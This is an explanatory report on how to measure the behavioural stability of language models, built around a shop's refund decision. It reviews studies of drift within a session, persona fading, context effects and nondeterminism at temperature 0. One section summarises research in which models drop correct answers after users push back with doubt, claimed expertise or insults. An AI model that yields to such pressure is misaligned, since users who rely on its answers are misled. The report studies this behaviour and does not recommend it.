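# Five kinds of behavioural stability in AI systems, and how to measure each

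## What is held fixed and what is varied

The behavioural stability of an AI system is the extent to which it makes the same decision, or shows the same disposition, when someone asks the question again. This report covers large language models, programs that take in and produce text, which companies use to answer customers, write software and do office work. "Again" can mean later in the same conversation, in a new conversation, in a different kind of task, after the provider has updated the service, or through another product that runs on the same model. Researchers tend to call all of these "consistency". *Taxonomy of LLM Consistency Issues*, a survey of the field, notes how loosely the literature uses the term, and its own category of self-contradiction includes conflicts both within a session and between sessions, although a model can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

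### The parts of the system

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which stay fixed after training unless someone trains the model further. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights. Developers access a model by name, and some names always refer to the same snapshot while others are redirected to newer snapshots. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each Claude model ID refers to one pinned version for the lifetime of that ID. These IDs have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, so an undated name can still refer to a single snapshot. In 2025 Anthropic also offered aliases ending in "-latest", which pointed automatically to the most recent snapshot. A tester who records only such an alias has not recorded which snapshot she tested.

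The model works in tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. At each step it gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

P(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

The drawing is called sampling, and T is the temperature, a setting that the developer can often choose. Suppose a decision hangs on a single token, with probability 0.9 for "approve" and 0.1 for "deny" at T = 1. At T = 0.5 the probability of "approve" rises to about 0.99, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.75. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a stability figure without its temperature means little. (Sampling is not the only source of variation between runs; floating-point arithmetic is another.)

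Programs send requests to a model through an API (application programming interface). OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". To hold a conversation, the developer's program resends the earlier messages with each new one. A session is therefore one conversation in which the input for each answer includes every earlier turn, which is why the model appears to remember them. OpenAI defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens in a single request, counting the input, the output and the reasoning tokens that a model produces before its answer. Once a session exceeds that limit, earlier turns must be dropped or replaced with a summary.

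Most customers use a model through a wrapper, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message) and perhaps a router that picks which model answers, tools such as a database lookup, stored memory, and filters on inputs and outputs. A scaffold is a wrapper that makes the model work in several steps or calls, often with tools. Stored memory can distort a stability test by carrying text from one session into the next, so that a new chat window is not a fresh start.

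### A refund that the policy leaves open

Suppose a shop uses a model to answer its customers. The shop grants refunds within 30 days of purchase and may grant later requests if the customer has a good reason. On day 34, a customer writes that she has been in hospital and asks for a refund on a pair of unworn shoes. The model must approve or deny the request, and the policy permits either.

Many of the conditions around that one decision could have been different. The customer could have worded her message differently, written in June instead of January, or used the shop's app instead of its website. Measurement theorists call each such condition a facet. For each of the five kinds of stability, one facet varies and the others are held fixed.

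| Kind | Held fixed | Varied | Claim it licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session repeatability | Snapshot, settings, wrapper, wording, the session itself | The turn at which the question comes, and so the text above it | If the customer asks again in this chat, she gets the same decision |
| Fresh-start consistency | Prompt, snapshot, settings, interface | The session, new and empty each time | Two customers who send this exact message get the same decision |
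| Cross-task consistency | Snapshot, settings, interface | The type of task | A model that is lenient about this refund is also lenient about late fees and warranty claims |
| Temporal stability | Prompt, settings, interface, the name by which the shop calls the model | The date, and any service update in between | What the shop saw in January still holds in June |
| Cross-interface consistency | Snapshot, the customer's message, the date as nearly as possible | The wrapper | What the shop saw through the API holds in its chat product |

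Rewording the request falls between the rows for fresh-start and cross-task consistency. Fresh-start consistency requires the same prompt, but asking for the same refund in other words is hardly a new type of task. Rewording is best treated as the first and smallest step towards cross-task consistency. If the shop's chosen model name refers to a pinned snapshot, the weights cannot change between January and June, so the test of temporal stability covers only the rest of the service. If the name is an alias, the test covers the weights as well.

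The table varies only one thing at a time so that testers can identify what caused a change. If the shop tests through the API in January and through its chat product in June, and approvals drop, it can't tell whether the date or the wrapper is responsible.

### One prompt, two tests

The simplest stability test measures single-prompt repeatability, the agreement among repeated answers to one fixed wording with everything else unchanged. The tester can ask for the refund decision repeatedly in one session or open a new session each time.

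Take new sessions first. Say that the model approves this request with probability *p*. Two new sessions share no earlier turns, so it is reasonable to treat their decisions as independent draws. Both approve with probability *p*², and both deny with probability (1 − *p*)². The agreement rate, the probability that two answers give the same decision, is therefore

A = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* = 0.9, the agreement rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so a model that approves nine times out of ten gives different answers to 18% of pairs of customers with the same story. The agreement rate is lowest, at 0.5, when the model approves half the time.

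The formula fails within a single session because the first decision is part of the input to the second. Let *a* be the probability of a second approval after a first approval, and *d* the probability of a second denial after a first denial. The agreement rate is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)*d*. If the model always copies its first decision, *a* and *d* are both 1, so the agreement rate is 1 for any *p*. A model that tosses a coin for its first answer and then copies it would score 1 in a single session and 0.5 across new sessions. If repeating the question instead tends to make the model reverse its answer, *a* and *d* drop and the single session gives the lower figure.

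*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison for current models. Each model chose between a gamble (an even chance of 20 units of play money or nothing) and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 units. These choices were used to estimate the model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment at which it is indifferent between the two options. In one condition all eleven sure payments appeared in a single context, and in another each appeared in a separate context. For Claude Opus 5 the certainty equivalent differed by 1.459 units between the two conditions, a larger shift than the paper reports for that model from reordering the options, changing the response format or rewording the prompt. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 it did not differ at all. (These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 is the least stable of the four, although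 the paper's text at one point describes it as the most stable.) The experiment is similar to the refund test but not equivalent, because its eleven questions were not repeats of one question and it used only one gamble. Still, the result is enough to show that one shared context and several separate ones should not be assumed to be interchangeable.

### Agreement beyond chance

An agreement rate of 0.82 sounds respectable. Whether it is depends on how much agreement would have turned up anyway. If the model approves nearly everything, two answers will usually match even when the details of the request make no difference to the decision. Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for this:

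κ = (A − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here A is the observed agreement rate, averaged over a set of requests. Aₑ is the agreement rate expected if each answer were an approval with probability equal to the overall approval rate, whatever the request. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

Suppose the shop tries 100 refund requests, and the model approves each with probability 0.9. Then A and Aₑ are both 0.82, and kappa is 0. If the model instead approves half of the requests with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, A is still 0.82, but the overall approval rate is one half, so Aₑ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.32 / 0.5 = 0.64. Kappa is higher in the second case because the model reliably distinguishes between the two groups of requests. Kappa therefore needs a varied set of requests, and a low value doesn't prove that the model behaves erratically. For the hospital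 customer's request alone, kappa is 0 by construction, and for a model that approves everything, it is undefined because the denominator is zero.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, use a different correction. They run an agent (a model that acts through tools) several times on each task, take the share of successes *p*, and score outcome consistency as (2*p* − 1)². This equals 2A − 1, which is what the kappa formula gives if chance agreement is always 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, the score is 0.64. Both sets of refund requests above would get this score, whereas kappa gives them 0 and 0.64, so anyone reporting "chance-corrected" consistency needs to state what they used as chance agreement.

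Their formula also gives values that are too high when there are few runs. With K runs per task, its expected value is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/K, which at *p* = 0.9 and two runs is 0.82 instead of 0.64. Counting pairs of separate runs avoids this problem. For example, ten sessions with nine approvals make 45 pairs, of which 36 agree, so the agreement rate is 0.80.

### A decision, a rate, a ranking

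So far, stability has meant that a single decision stays the same. People who call a model stable often mean that something else does, such as its approval rate. Suppose the shop's 100 requests are numbered, and the model approves numbers 1 to 70 before an update and 31 to 100 after it. The approval rate is 70% both times, but 60 of the 100 customers would have received a different decision.

Published metrics can hide changes in which tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues score robustness to rewording as accuracy on the reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that succeeds at different tasks after the rewording, but at equally many, therefore scores 1. The ratio is a good measure of whether the success rate holds up, but it doesn't measure whether results on individual tasks stay the same. In the same paper, they similarly object that accuracy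 alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often.

The certainty equivalent in the gambling experiment also summarises many choices. A model is by definition indifferent at that point, so individual choices near it may go either way even when the estimate barely changes between runs.

A ranking is coarser still. Suppose model X approves 80 requests in 100 through the API and model Y approves 60, while in the chat product the figures are 60 and 40. Both rates have fallen by 20 percentage points, but X is still more lenient. A shop choosing between X and Y may need only the ranking, though it would be a poor basis for a refund budget. Rankings can also be fragile. If X approves 61 requests and Y approves 60, two changed decisions can reverse the order.

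### Older names for the same distinctions

Other sciences met these problems long before language models existed. The standard dictionary of measurement science is the International Vocabulary of Metrology, also known as JCGM 200, which OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, distributes in its 2012 edition. It uses "precision" for the closeness of agreement between repeated measurements under specified conditions, and distinguishes the conditions:

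- Repeatability is precision with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period.
- Intermediate precision keeps the procedure and the location but extends the period, and allows other changes, such as new calibrations, operators or measuring systems.
- Reproducibility is precision across different locations, operators and measuring systems, which may even follow different procedures.

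Under this vocabulary, a specification for either of the two wider conditions should also list, as far as practical, what changed and what did not. Many reports of model "consistency" give less detail.

Mikaelson and colleagues apply a similar pair of terms from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing, to models. Test-retest reliability is how consistently a test gives the same answer when it is repeated, and they equate repeating the test with running one prompt several times. Parallel-forms reliability is how well different versions of a test that should measure the same thing agree, and they equate those versions with reworded prompts. None of these terms matches the five kinds exactly.

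| Kind | Nearest term in metrology | Nearest term in psychometrics | Where the fit is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-session repeatability | Repeatability | Test-retest | The first answer enters the input, so the second reading is of an altered object |
| Fresh-start consistency | Repeatability | Test-retest | People remember the first test, and retests usually come after an interval; a new session has neither feature |
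| Cross-task consistency | None | Parallel forms, for rewordings only | A warranty claim is not another version of the refund test; psychologists would discuss it under validity |
| Temporal stability | Intermediate precision | Test-retest over a long interval | The instruments may change while the object stays the same, but an update can replace the object |
| Cross-interface consistency | Reproducibility | None close | The wrapper is partly the instrument and partly the thing under test |

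Metrologists are familiar with the problem in the first row. The 2012 vocabulary notes that a measurement can change what it measures, as when a voltmeter lowers the voltage of the battery under test. Metrologists correct the reading, but there is no accepted correction for a model that has just read its own previous decision.

"Test-retest" is the term most likely to mislead, because this one term from human testing covers three rows of the table. When a person takes a test twice, the second result can be affected by both their memory of the first sitting and whatever has changed since. With a model, the tester can separate the two by choosing whether to keep the earlier turns and whether to wait before retesting.

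A more basic mismatch is that, under the 2012 vocabulary, measurement does not apply to nominal properties such as the colour of a paint sample, which have no magnitude. "Approve" or "deny" is a nominal property, so strictly the shop can measure the repeatability of an approval rate but not of a single refund decision. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), from the joint committee behind the vocabulary, record a mandate to expand the treatment of nominal properties. They also mention a workshop on artificial intelligence whose takeaways included the relevance of uncertainty in AI classification. The draft fourth edition, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), went to a vote between April and July 2026. It adds a chapter on the "examination" of nominal properties, but the chapter has no entry for repeatability. The nearest official wording is in chemistry, where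 IUPAC's *intermediate precision condition* restates that term for repeated examinations over an extended period. In the meantime, the agreement rate can be used for yes/no decisions in the way a standard deviation is used for lengths and weights.

### Stable and wrong

Precision is how close repeated results are to one another. The 2012 vocabulary defines trueness as how close the average of infinitely many repeated results would be to a reference value. Poor trueness comes from systematic error, which repetition doesn't reveal because the error stays constant or varies predictably from one repeat to the next.

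If the customer requests her refund on day 12 instead of day 34, the policy clearly entitles her to it. A model that denies the request in every session still has an agreement rate of 1. It would also get a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of outcome consistency, because a success rate of 0 gives (0 − 1)² = 1. They intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, so a weak agent can count as consistent and a strong one as inconsistent.

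On day 34, by contrast, there is no reference value, so a model that approves half the time breaks no rule with any single answer. The inconsistency is visible only when two customers with the same story compare their replies, so a test for correctness would never catch it.

More stability is not always better. Mikaelson and colleagues think small, irrelevant changes should generally make no difference, but they point out that consistency across contexts may be undesirable where different contexts call for different attitudes to risk. The shop would probably want a model that is generous about unworn shoes and strict about opened medicine, even though such a model would score poorly on cross-task consistency.

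## Repeatability within one session

Suppose the shop's model refuses the refund on day 34, and the customer sends the same message again in the same chat. The input now includes the refusal, so the model samples its second answer from new probabilities that depend on its first answer.

With *p*, *a* and *d* as before (the probabilities of a first approval, of a second approval after a first, and of a second denial after a first), the difference that the first answer makes is

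*c* = *a* − (1 − *d*) = *a* + *d* − 1

This is the chance of approval after an earlier approval minus the chance of approval after an earlier denial. It is 0 if the first answer has no effect, 1 if the model always repeats its first answer and −1 if it always reverses it. If *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0.98 and *d* = 0.7, then *c* is 0.68, and agreement is 0.95 within a session and 0.82 between two new sessions. A customer whose first request is denied has a 30% chance of approval if she asks again in the same chat and a 90% chance if she opens a new one. This difference has little effect on the agreement rate because first denials are rare.

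A tester has to calculate *c* separately for each request. Strong requests tend to get two approvals and weak ones two denials even if the first answer has no effect on the second, so pooling results across requests makes any model appear to copy its first answer.

Because of this dependence, repeats within a session also carry less information than the same number of independent answers. If every pair of *n* answers has correlation *r*, they estimate the approval rate about as precisely as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent answers would. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore equivalent to fewer than two independent answers, and ten that always match are equivalent to one.

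### Why neither figure bounds the other

The coin-tossing model from the refund example, which copies its first answer, scores 100% on within-session repeatability and 50% on fresh-start consistency. A model can also score low on within-session repeatability and high on fresh-start consistency.

A model could approve a refund in its first answer of every session, then reverse its previous answer each time the customer asks again. Its first answers would agree 100% of the time across sessions, while consecutive answers within a session would agree 0% of the time. A shop that tested the model only in new chats would find it perfectly stable and miss that it denies an approved refund when a customer asks a second time.

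So a high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on the other. Fresh-start consistency depends only on *p*, and *a* and *d* can vary independently of *p*. When *p* = 1, within-session agreement equals *a*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The agreement rate over all pairs of answers works well across sessions, but it is also misleading for the self-reversing model within one session. Ten answers would be five approvals and five denials, so 20 of the 45 possible pairs agree. The resulting rate of 0.44 is about what coin flips would produce, even though the model has no randomness in it. Reporting the rate separately for each distance between answers avoids this mistake, because neighbouring answers never agree and answers two apart always do.

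### Four ways to ask twice

"Asking again in the same session" covers at least four different tests.

| Test | In the refund chat | What can affect the later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asking again at once | The same message directly after the decision | The first decision, and the fact that someone is asking twice |
| Asking after unrelated turns | Ten turns about shoe sizes and delivery times, then the same message | The first decision, plus the length and content of the chat in between |
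| Asking after a challenge | "I think you've got that wrong. Can I have the refund?" | The first decision and the objection, which pull in opposite directions |
| Many related decisions in one context | Forty customers' requests in one input | The other requests and decisions, which serve as a scale for comparison |

Three kinds of behaviour can make answers change or stay the same in these tests. Copying means that a later answer resembles the earlier one more than a fresh session's answer would, and it is measured against new sessions or against a transcript with a different first answer. Drift means that answers change as the conversation continues, without anyone pressing for it, and it is measured against an earlier point in the conversation. Yielding means that an answer changes because the user objected, and it is measured against a repeat of the question without the objection. Published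 experiments often lack the comparison needed to tell which of the three occurred.

### Twenty chances to change a decision

The largest of these experiments comes close to immediately repeating the same question. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, in which children could eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model answered either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating ended the episode with a reward of 1, and waiting to the end earned 2. The input at each step included the episode's history and the number of minutes that had passed. Eight models were each tested under 64 conditions, which combined personas (such as a child who craves the marshmallow), visibility of other agents' choices, and optional or compulsory use of a self-questioning tool. The experiment had 84,540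 episodes, all run at a temperature of 0.5.

The models ate the marshmallow in 14,025 episodes, or 16.6% (the paper gives 17.6%). They ate at the first step in 6.2% of episodes, but at each later step they ate in an average of about 0.7% of the episodes still running. Copying would produce this pattern, because a model that copies is far more likely to write "I wait" once its input already contains one.

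The risk of eating could also have fallen without any copying of earlier answers. Survival analysts, who study the time until an event, know that average risk falls over time in any mixed population because the cases most at risk drop out first. If a few persona and model combinations ate almost at once and the rest almost never did, the average risk would drop sharply after the first step. The combinations did differ greatly. At any given step, the odds of eating were 8.65 times as high for a child persona as for an adult one. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because no condition removed the history from the input. Running step 10 without the earlier answers, or with invented ones, would have separated them.

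Late failures are better evidence of drift. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, two small open models, the risk rose again between minutes 14 and 19, when the input already held more than a dozen "I wait" answers and copying them should have lowered the risk. However, the question varied slightly because the minute count changed at every step. The reasons the models gave also shifted, from craving in early failures towards cost-benefit arguments and fatigue in late ones. Bogdanov and colleagues think the models reproduce how people write about self-control, and do not suggest that the models actually tire.

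Another limit of the design is that it measures only whether a model sticks with waiting, because eating ends the episode. In the refund notation, it estimates *a* but not *d*.

### Eighteen turns without pressure

The most informative experiment on drift over unrelated turns is by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*. They instructed seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, to play an adult with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, and also tested each model with no persona. In each of 1,370 conversations, the model talked about its working day for 18 turns with a second model, which asked simple questions and offered no opinions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the first model filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three other model instances, which had not seen the persona instructions, rated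 the conversation so far on the observer's version of the questionnaire.

| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Default | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

Self-reports barely changed, while observer ratings of the high and moderate personas fell. The difference was clearest for GPT 5.1. In the high condition, its observer rating fell from 17.5 to 12.0, while its self-report went from 25.7 to 25.9. Observer ratings in that condition fell by only 1.3 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

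The persona instructions give the model direct access to the right answers, so its stable self-reports do not establish a stable disposition. A model told that it "frequently" loses focus can give that answer on a questionnaire at any turn, whatever it has been doing in between. If earlier questionnaires stayed in the input, which the paper does not state, the model could also have copied its answers from them. A test that asks a model to describe itself may mostly measure how well it restates its instructions.

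The fading could be steeper than the table suggests. Observers rated everything said so far, so the turn-18 score includes the first six turns. If raters simply averaged over turns, a fall from 17.5 to 14.0 in the high condition would mean that the last six turns scored about 11. But raters may treat long texts differently from short ones, and their agreement fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. The conversation may also have moved on to subjects that gave less opportunity to express the persona. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues raise both possibilities, and their data do not exclude either.

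They also ran 3,473 separate conversations in which each model wrote one account of a working day and filled in the questionnaire once. Persona, model and wording accounted for all but 6.8% of the variance in self-reports and 7.2% of the variance in observer ratings. In the long conversations, differences between conversations made up 5.5% of the variance in self-reports, and unexplained variation within conversations made up 2.6%. Reports from the same conversation were thus more alike than reports from different conversations. Part of the 5.5% arises because the statistical model assumes that a change of wording shifts every persona's score equally. In fact, the moderate persona scored about 12.5 when the instructions used numbers and about 19 when they used prose, and the model counts such differences as variation between conversations.

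The same analysis attributes only 1.3% of the variance in observer ratings to the turn, which the paper interprets as high stability over time. But the personas were built to differ, and they account for 80% of the variance. A drop of a fifth in the high persona's score looks tiny next to the 17-point gap between the high and low personas. For a shop whose model becomes a fifth less strict over a long chat, the larger difference between strict and lenient models is irrelevant.

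### Answers under challenge

Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, tested how models respond when the user objects. They gave 700 multiple-choice questions to six models from 2024 and early 2025, then challenged the correct answers. Their eight follow-up messages included "Are you sure?", claims of expertise, an insult and a wrong answer presented as obviously right. In one experiment, they repeated the same message for eight rounds. In the other, they used all eight messages in random order in one conversation.

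With the mixed messages, GPT-4o started at 78% accuracy and averaged 71% over the eight rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started higher, at 85%, and averaged 63%. The later figures seem to count questions missed at the outset as wrong throughout. If so, GPT-4o kept roughly nine in ten of its correct answers and Claude three in four. The more accurate model was the less steady one, so accuracy in a single answer was a poor guide to which model would hold its position. (The paper also reports the round in which answers first changed, but its text and its table disagree for two models.)

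A model that abandons a correct answer when challenged may return to it in a later round. With the same message repeated in every round, Gemini 1.5 Flash dropped from 67% accuracy after the first challenge to 27% after the second, and then stayed near 32%. Claude's accuracy rose from 48% in the fourth round to 60% in the fifth, so at least 12% of its answers went from wrong back to right after the same message that had preceded the error. This behaviour is a milder form of that of the hypothetical model that reverses itself whenever someone asks.

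Most of these changes are probably yielding, since the challenges are the obvious difference between the first answer and the later ones. But every follow-up is a challenge, the mildest being "Are you sure?" Without a condition in which the user merely repeats the question, nobody can tell how many answers would have changed anyway. The levels were also measured on models that providers have since replaced, and current models may yield less or more.

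Li and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 64% when the system prompt described a friendly user who might not fully understand, compared with 71% for a sceptical one. When they added a confidence score, computed from the model's token probabilities, to each earlier answer in the conversation, accuracy stayed between 74% and 76% in all eight rounds. Developers can therefore change how repeatable a session is by changing what its transcript contains.

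In the multiple-choice test, every change away from the first answer is an error, but a model may be right to change a refund decision that the policy leaves open. For example, a customer who objects that she was in hospital may be giving it a good reason to do so. A shop that wants to measure yielding therefore has to use objections that add no new facts.

### Many decisions in one context

When a single input holds many related decisions, the model can compare them. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, varied this directly. Models rated how winning or losing amounts between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These ratings are outputs to be explained, and the paper makes no claim that the models feel anything. Two models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, ran in three conditions with 30 simulated participants each:

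- separate calls, each with one amount and no history
- separate calls that also listed the model's own earlier trials and answers
- one call with the whole list of amounts

The researchers fitted each set of ratings with a power function. For a gain of *x* pounds, the rating is

*v*(*x*) = *βx*^*ρ*

where *β* is the rating of a £1 gain and *ρ* is the curvature. With *ρ* = 1, twice the money gets twice the rating. With *ρ* = 0.2, twice the money raises the rating by only 15%.

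| Condition | GPT-5 nano, *β* | GPT-5 nano, *ρ* | Kimi K2.5, *β* | Kimi K2.5, *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 26.7 | 0.16 | 18.4 | 0.20 |
| Calls with own earlier trials | 20.8 | 0.34 | 11.0 | 0.56 |
| One call for the whole task | 1.6 | 0.98 | 4.6 | 0.96 |

For GPT-5 nano, the fitted rating of winning £1 fell from about 27 to under 2, depending only on what else was in the input. The curvature changed in the same order when the researchers replaced the gambles with stock prices. This is neither copying in the simple sense nor yielding. With other amounts in view, the models seem to spread their ratings over the scale, as people often do. Presenting the whole task in one call also changes the format of the answer, which might encourage an even spread by itself. The condition with earlier trials keeps the one-at-a-time format and still shows a clear shift, so format can't explain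 everything. (The history there appeared inside the user's message, though, whereas in an ordinary chat the model's earlier answers stand as its own turns.)

The condition with earlier trials also shows the best sign of copying in any of these experiments. Its 30 simulated participants varied widely, with some producing nearly straight lines and others jumping almost at once to the end of the scale. This pattern would appear if early ratings differed by chance or because of the order of the amounts, and later ratings followed them. Ratings would then be consistent within each session but differ between sessions. That resembles the coin-tossing copier, with a rating scale in place of a yes/no answer.

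Choices between a gamble and a sure amount were less sensitive to context. Marks and Vollberg estimated the weight of losses relative to gains, with 1 meaning equal weight. Across the three conditions, the figure stayed between 1.005 and 1.04 for GPT-5 nano and between 1.07 and 1.28 for Kimi K2.5. They point out that a choice always contains something to compare with, even in a separate call. For the shop, this suggests that scoring a refund claim from 1 to 10 may depend more on the surrounding claims than picking the stronger of two. Context can still affect choices, however. In the gambling experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues, one model in four showed a large shift.

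Adding context can make separate sessions more or less alike. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, gave models two personality questionnaires totalling 71 questions, answered on a five-point scale. They ran each questionnaire 250 times in different question orders at a temperature of 0, and measured the standard deviation of the answers to each question across runs. Including the earlier questions and answers in the input reduced this spread for models with more than 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and sharply increased it for smaller ones. Only four of the 23 models in this comparison were in the larger group, so the threshold is rough.

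This spread measures agreement between sessions, since no run asked the same question twice. It shows that a transcript can either increase or reduce consistency. Earlier answers give a model something to stay consistent with, but changing the question order also changes the text that comes before each question. In the smaller models the second effect was evidently stronger, and putting all the questions into one session made the sessions less consistent with each other.

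## Consistency across fresh sessions

When a customer opens a new chat and sends the same message again, the model has no earlier answer to copy. If its decision changes, then random sampling picked different tokens, the arithmetic behind the token scores rounded differently, or the two inputs were not identical. A tester has to confirm that the inputs were identical before measuring the effects of sampling and rounding.

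### What makes a start fresh

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, defines behavioural consistency over independent runs "with identical context". For a service in daily use, identical context comes down to six conditions:

- The context is empty apart from the standing system prompt and the test message.
- Stored memory and personalisation are off.
- The model's name leads to the same snapshot each time.
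- Settings such as temperature, maximum length and reasoning effort stay the same.
- The request goes through the same interface.
- The repeats follow within hours, so that a service update is unlikely to come between them.

Stored memory breaks the first two conditions. Suppose the shop's chat product writes a short note after every conversation and adds it to the start of the next one. After Monday's test, the note is "was in hospital, refund approved". When the tester opens a new chat on Tuesday and sends the same message, the model's input also includes Monday's decision. She is then measuring something close to within-session repeatability. If the model copies that decision, it will look more consistent than it would be with two separate customers.

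Account signals, such as the customer's country, language or order history, are harder to notice. A wrapper may insert them into the prompt, in which case two testers with separate accounts send different prompts without knowing it. A tester who always uses her own account never sees the variation between customers.

Even a change of date between runs can distort the test. Suppose the customer writes that she bought the shoes on 1 May, and the system prompt states today's date. If the runs start late on 31 May and end after midnight, some fall on day 30, when the policy guarantees the refund, and others on day 31, when it doesn't. The model may be right to answer differently, but the test would count the change as inconsistency.

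Through the API, the tester writes the whole request, so she can save every request and compare them character by character. In a chat product she sees only her own message, so if the answers agree less often across sessions there, the cause may be text that the product added to her message.

### Random draws

The decision can change even when the inputs are identical, because the software draws each token at random. Most decisions depend on more than one draw. A model that reasons before it answers may produce thousands of tokens first, and any of them can shift the reasoning towards approval or denial. The approval rate *p* is the total probability of all the token sequences that end in approval, so the tester has to estimate it from repeated sessions rather than from the probability of one word.

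A developer can make the draws repeat by fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its apparently random choices. This takes no extra computing time, but every session then gives the same answer. If *p* is 0.9, that answer is a denial for one seed in ten. The agreement rate is 1 whichever answer the seed produces, so it can't be used to estimate *p*.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draws, because the software then always picks the highest-scoring token. It picks a word with a probability of 0.51 as consistently as one with 0.99, so the setting hides how close the decision was. Rabanser and colleagues, who used temperature 0 wherever they could, warn that it may overstate the reliability of agents that are most accurate at a higher temperature. They also note that users can't set the temperature of reasoning models.

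Setting the temperature to 0 removes most, but not all, of the variation in wording. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs. The result was 0.99 at a temperature of 0.7 and 0.24 at 0. A score of 0.24 means that each prompt produced five to seven different texts, although Nicholson takes it to mean that about a quarter of runs differ. Even 30 identical answers would score 0.03. The study compares only wording and covers two small models, so its exact figures matter less than its finding that some variation remains at temperature 0.

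### Rounding at temperature 0

The remaining variation comes from rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which numbers are added. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits and round after each step. With three digits, 1230 + 4 gives 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1230 + 8 gives 1238, which rounds to 1240. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models, keeps only two to three decimal digits.

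According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), computing a model's token scores normally involves no operation whose order depends on which of a graphics chip's cores finishes first. The lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same result each time. The paper therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order changes because cores finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable sequence.

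The lab instead blames batching. To save time, a server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch changes with the traffic. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, split up sums differently depending on the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum. In a small one, some cores would stand idle, so the kernel divides one sum among several cores and combines the partial results. The rounding in one customer's results therefore depends on how many other requests are in the batch. The server as a whole is deterministic, since the same set of requests always gives the same outputs, but no customer can see or control the other requests.

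Rounding in attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, can also depend on whether the server processes a prompt in one piece or reuses a stored computation for the opening part. Sessions that appear fresh can therefore differ in rounding because an earlier session used the same system prompt.

These differences are tiny, and most don't change the output. As *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains, the highest-scoring token usually stays highest, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their order. The model then picks a different token, and everything after it may diverge because each new token depends on the text so far. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how small discrepancies also build up inside the computation, passing from kernel to kernel and layer to layer before they affect a token.

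Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The lab requested 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long, and got 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two completions match word for word less than 8% of the time. Yet all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Two completions agree at that token 98% of the time, and both answers are true, since Queens is part of New York City. A shop that compared full replies would find its model very unstable, even though its refund decisions might hardly ever change.

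Rounding can have a larger effect when a decision is nearly tied. If "approve" and "deny" score almost the same, server traffic can decide the case at temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats the effect of rounding as a shift in token probabilities, with possible consequences at any temperature. For a single decision, though, the shift matters less at higher temperatures. Moving the probability of approval from 0.500 to 0.501 can turn a denial into an approval at temperature 0, but it barely changes the agreement rate when the draw is random.

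Fresh sessions should be run close together so that the service is unlikely to be updated between them, but batching can make sessions that are too close less independent. Ten sessions run in one quiet hour may all be processed in batches of similar size, with similar rounding, and the result may not hold when traffic is heavier. Spreading the sessions over a working day covers more of the range of traffic and still leaves little time for an update.

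### What exact repetition costs

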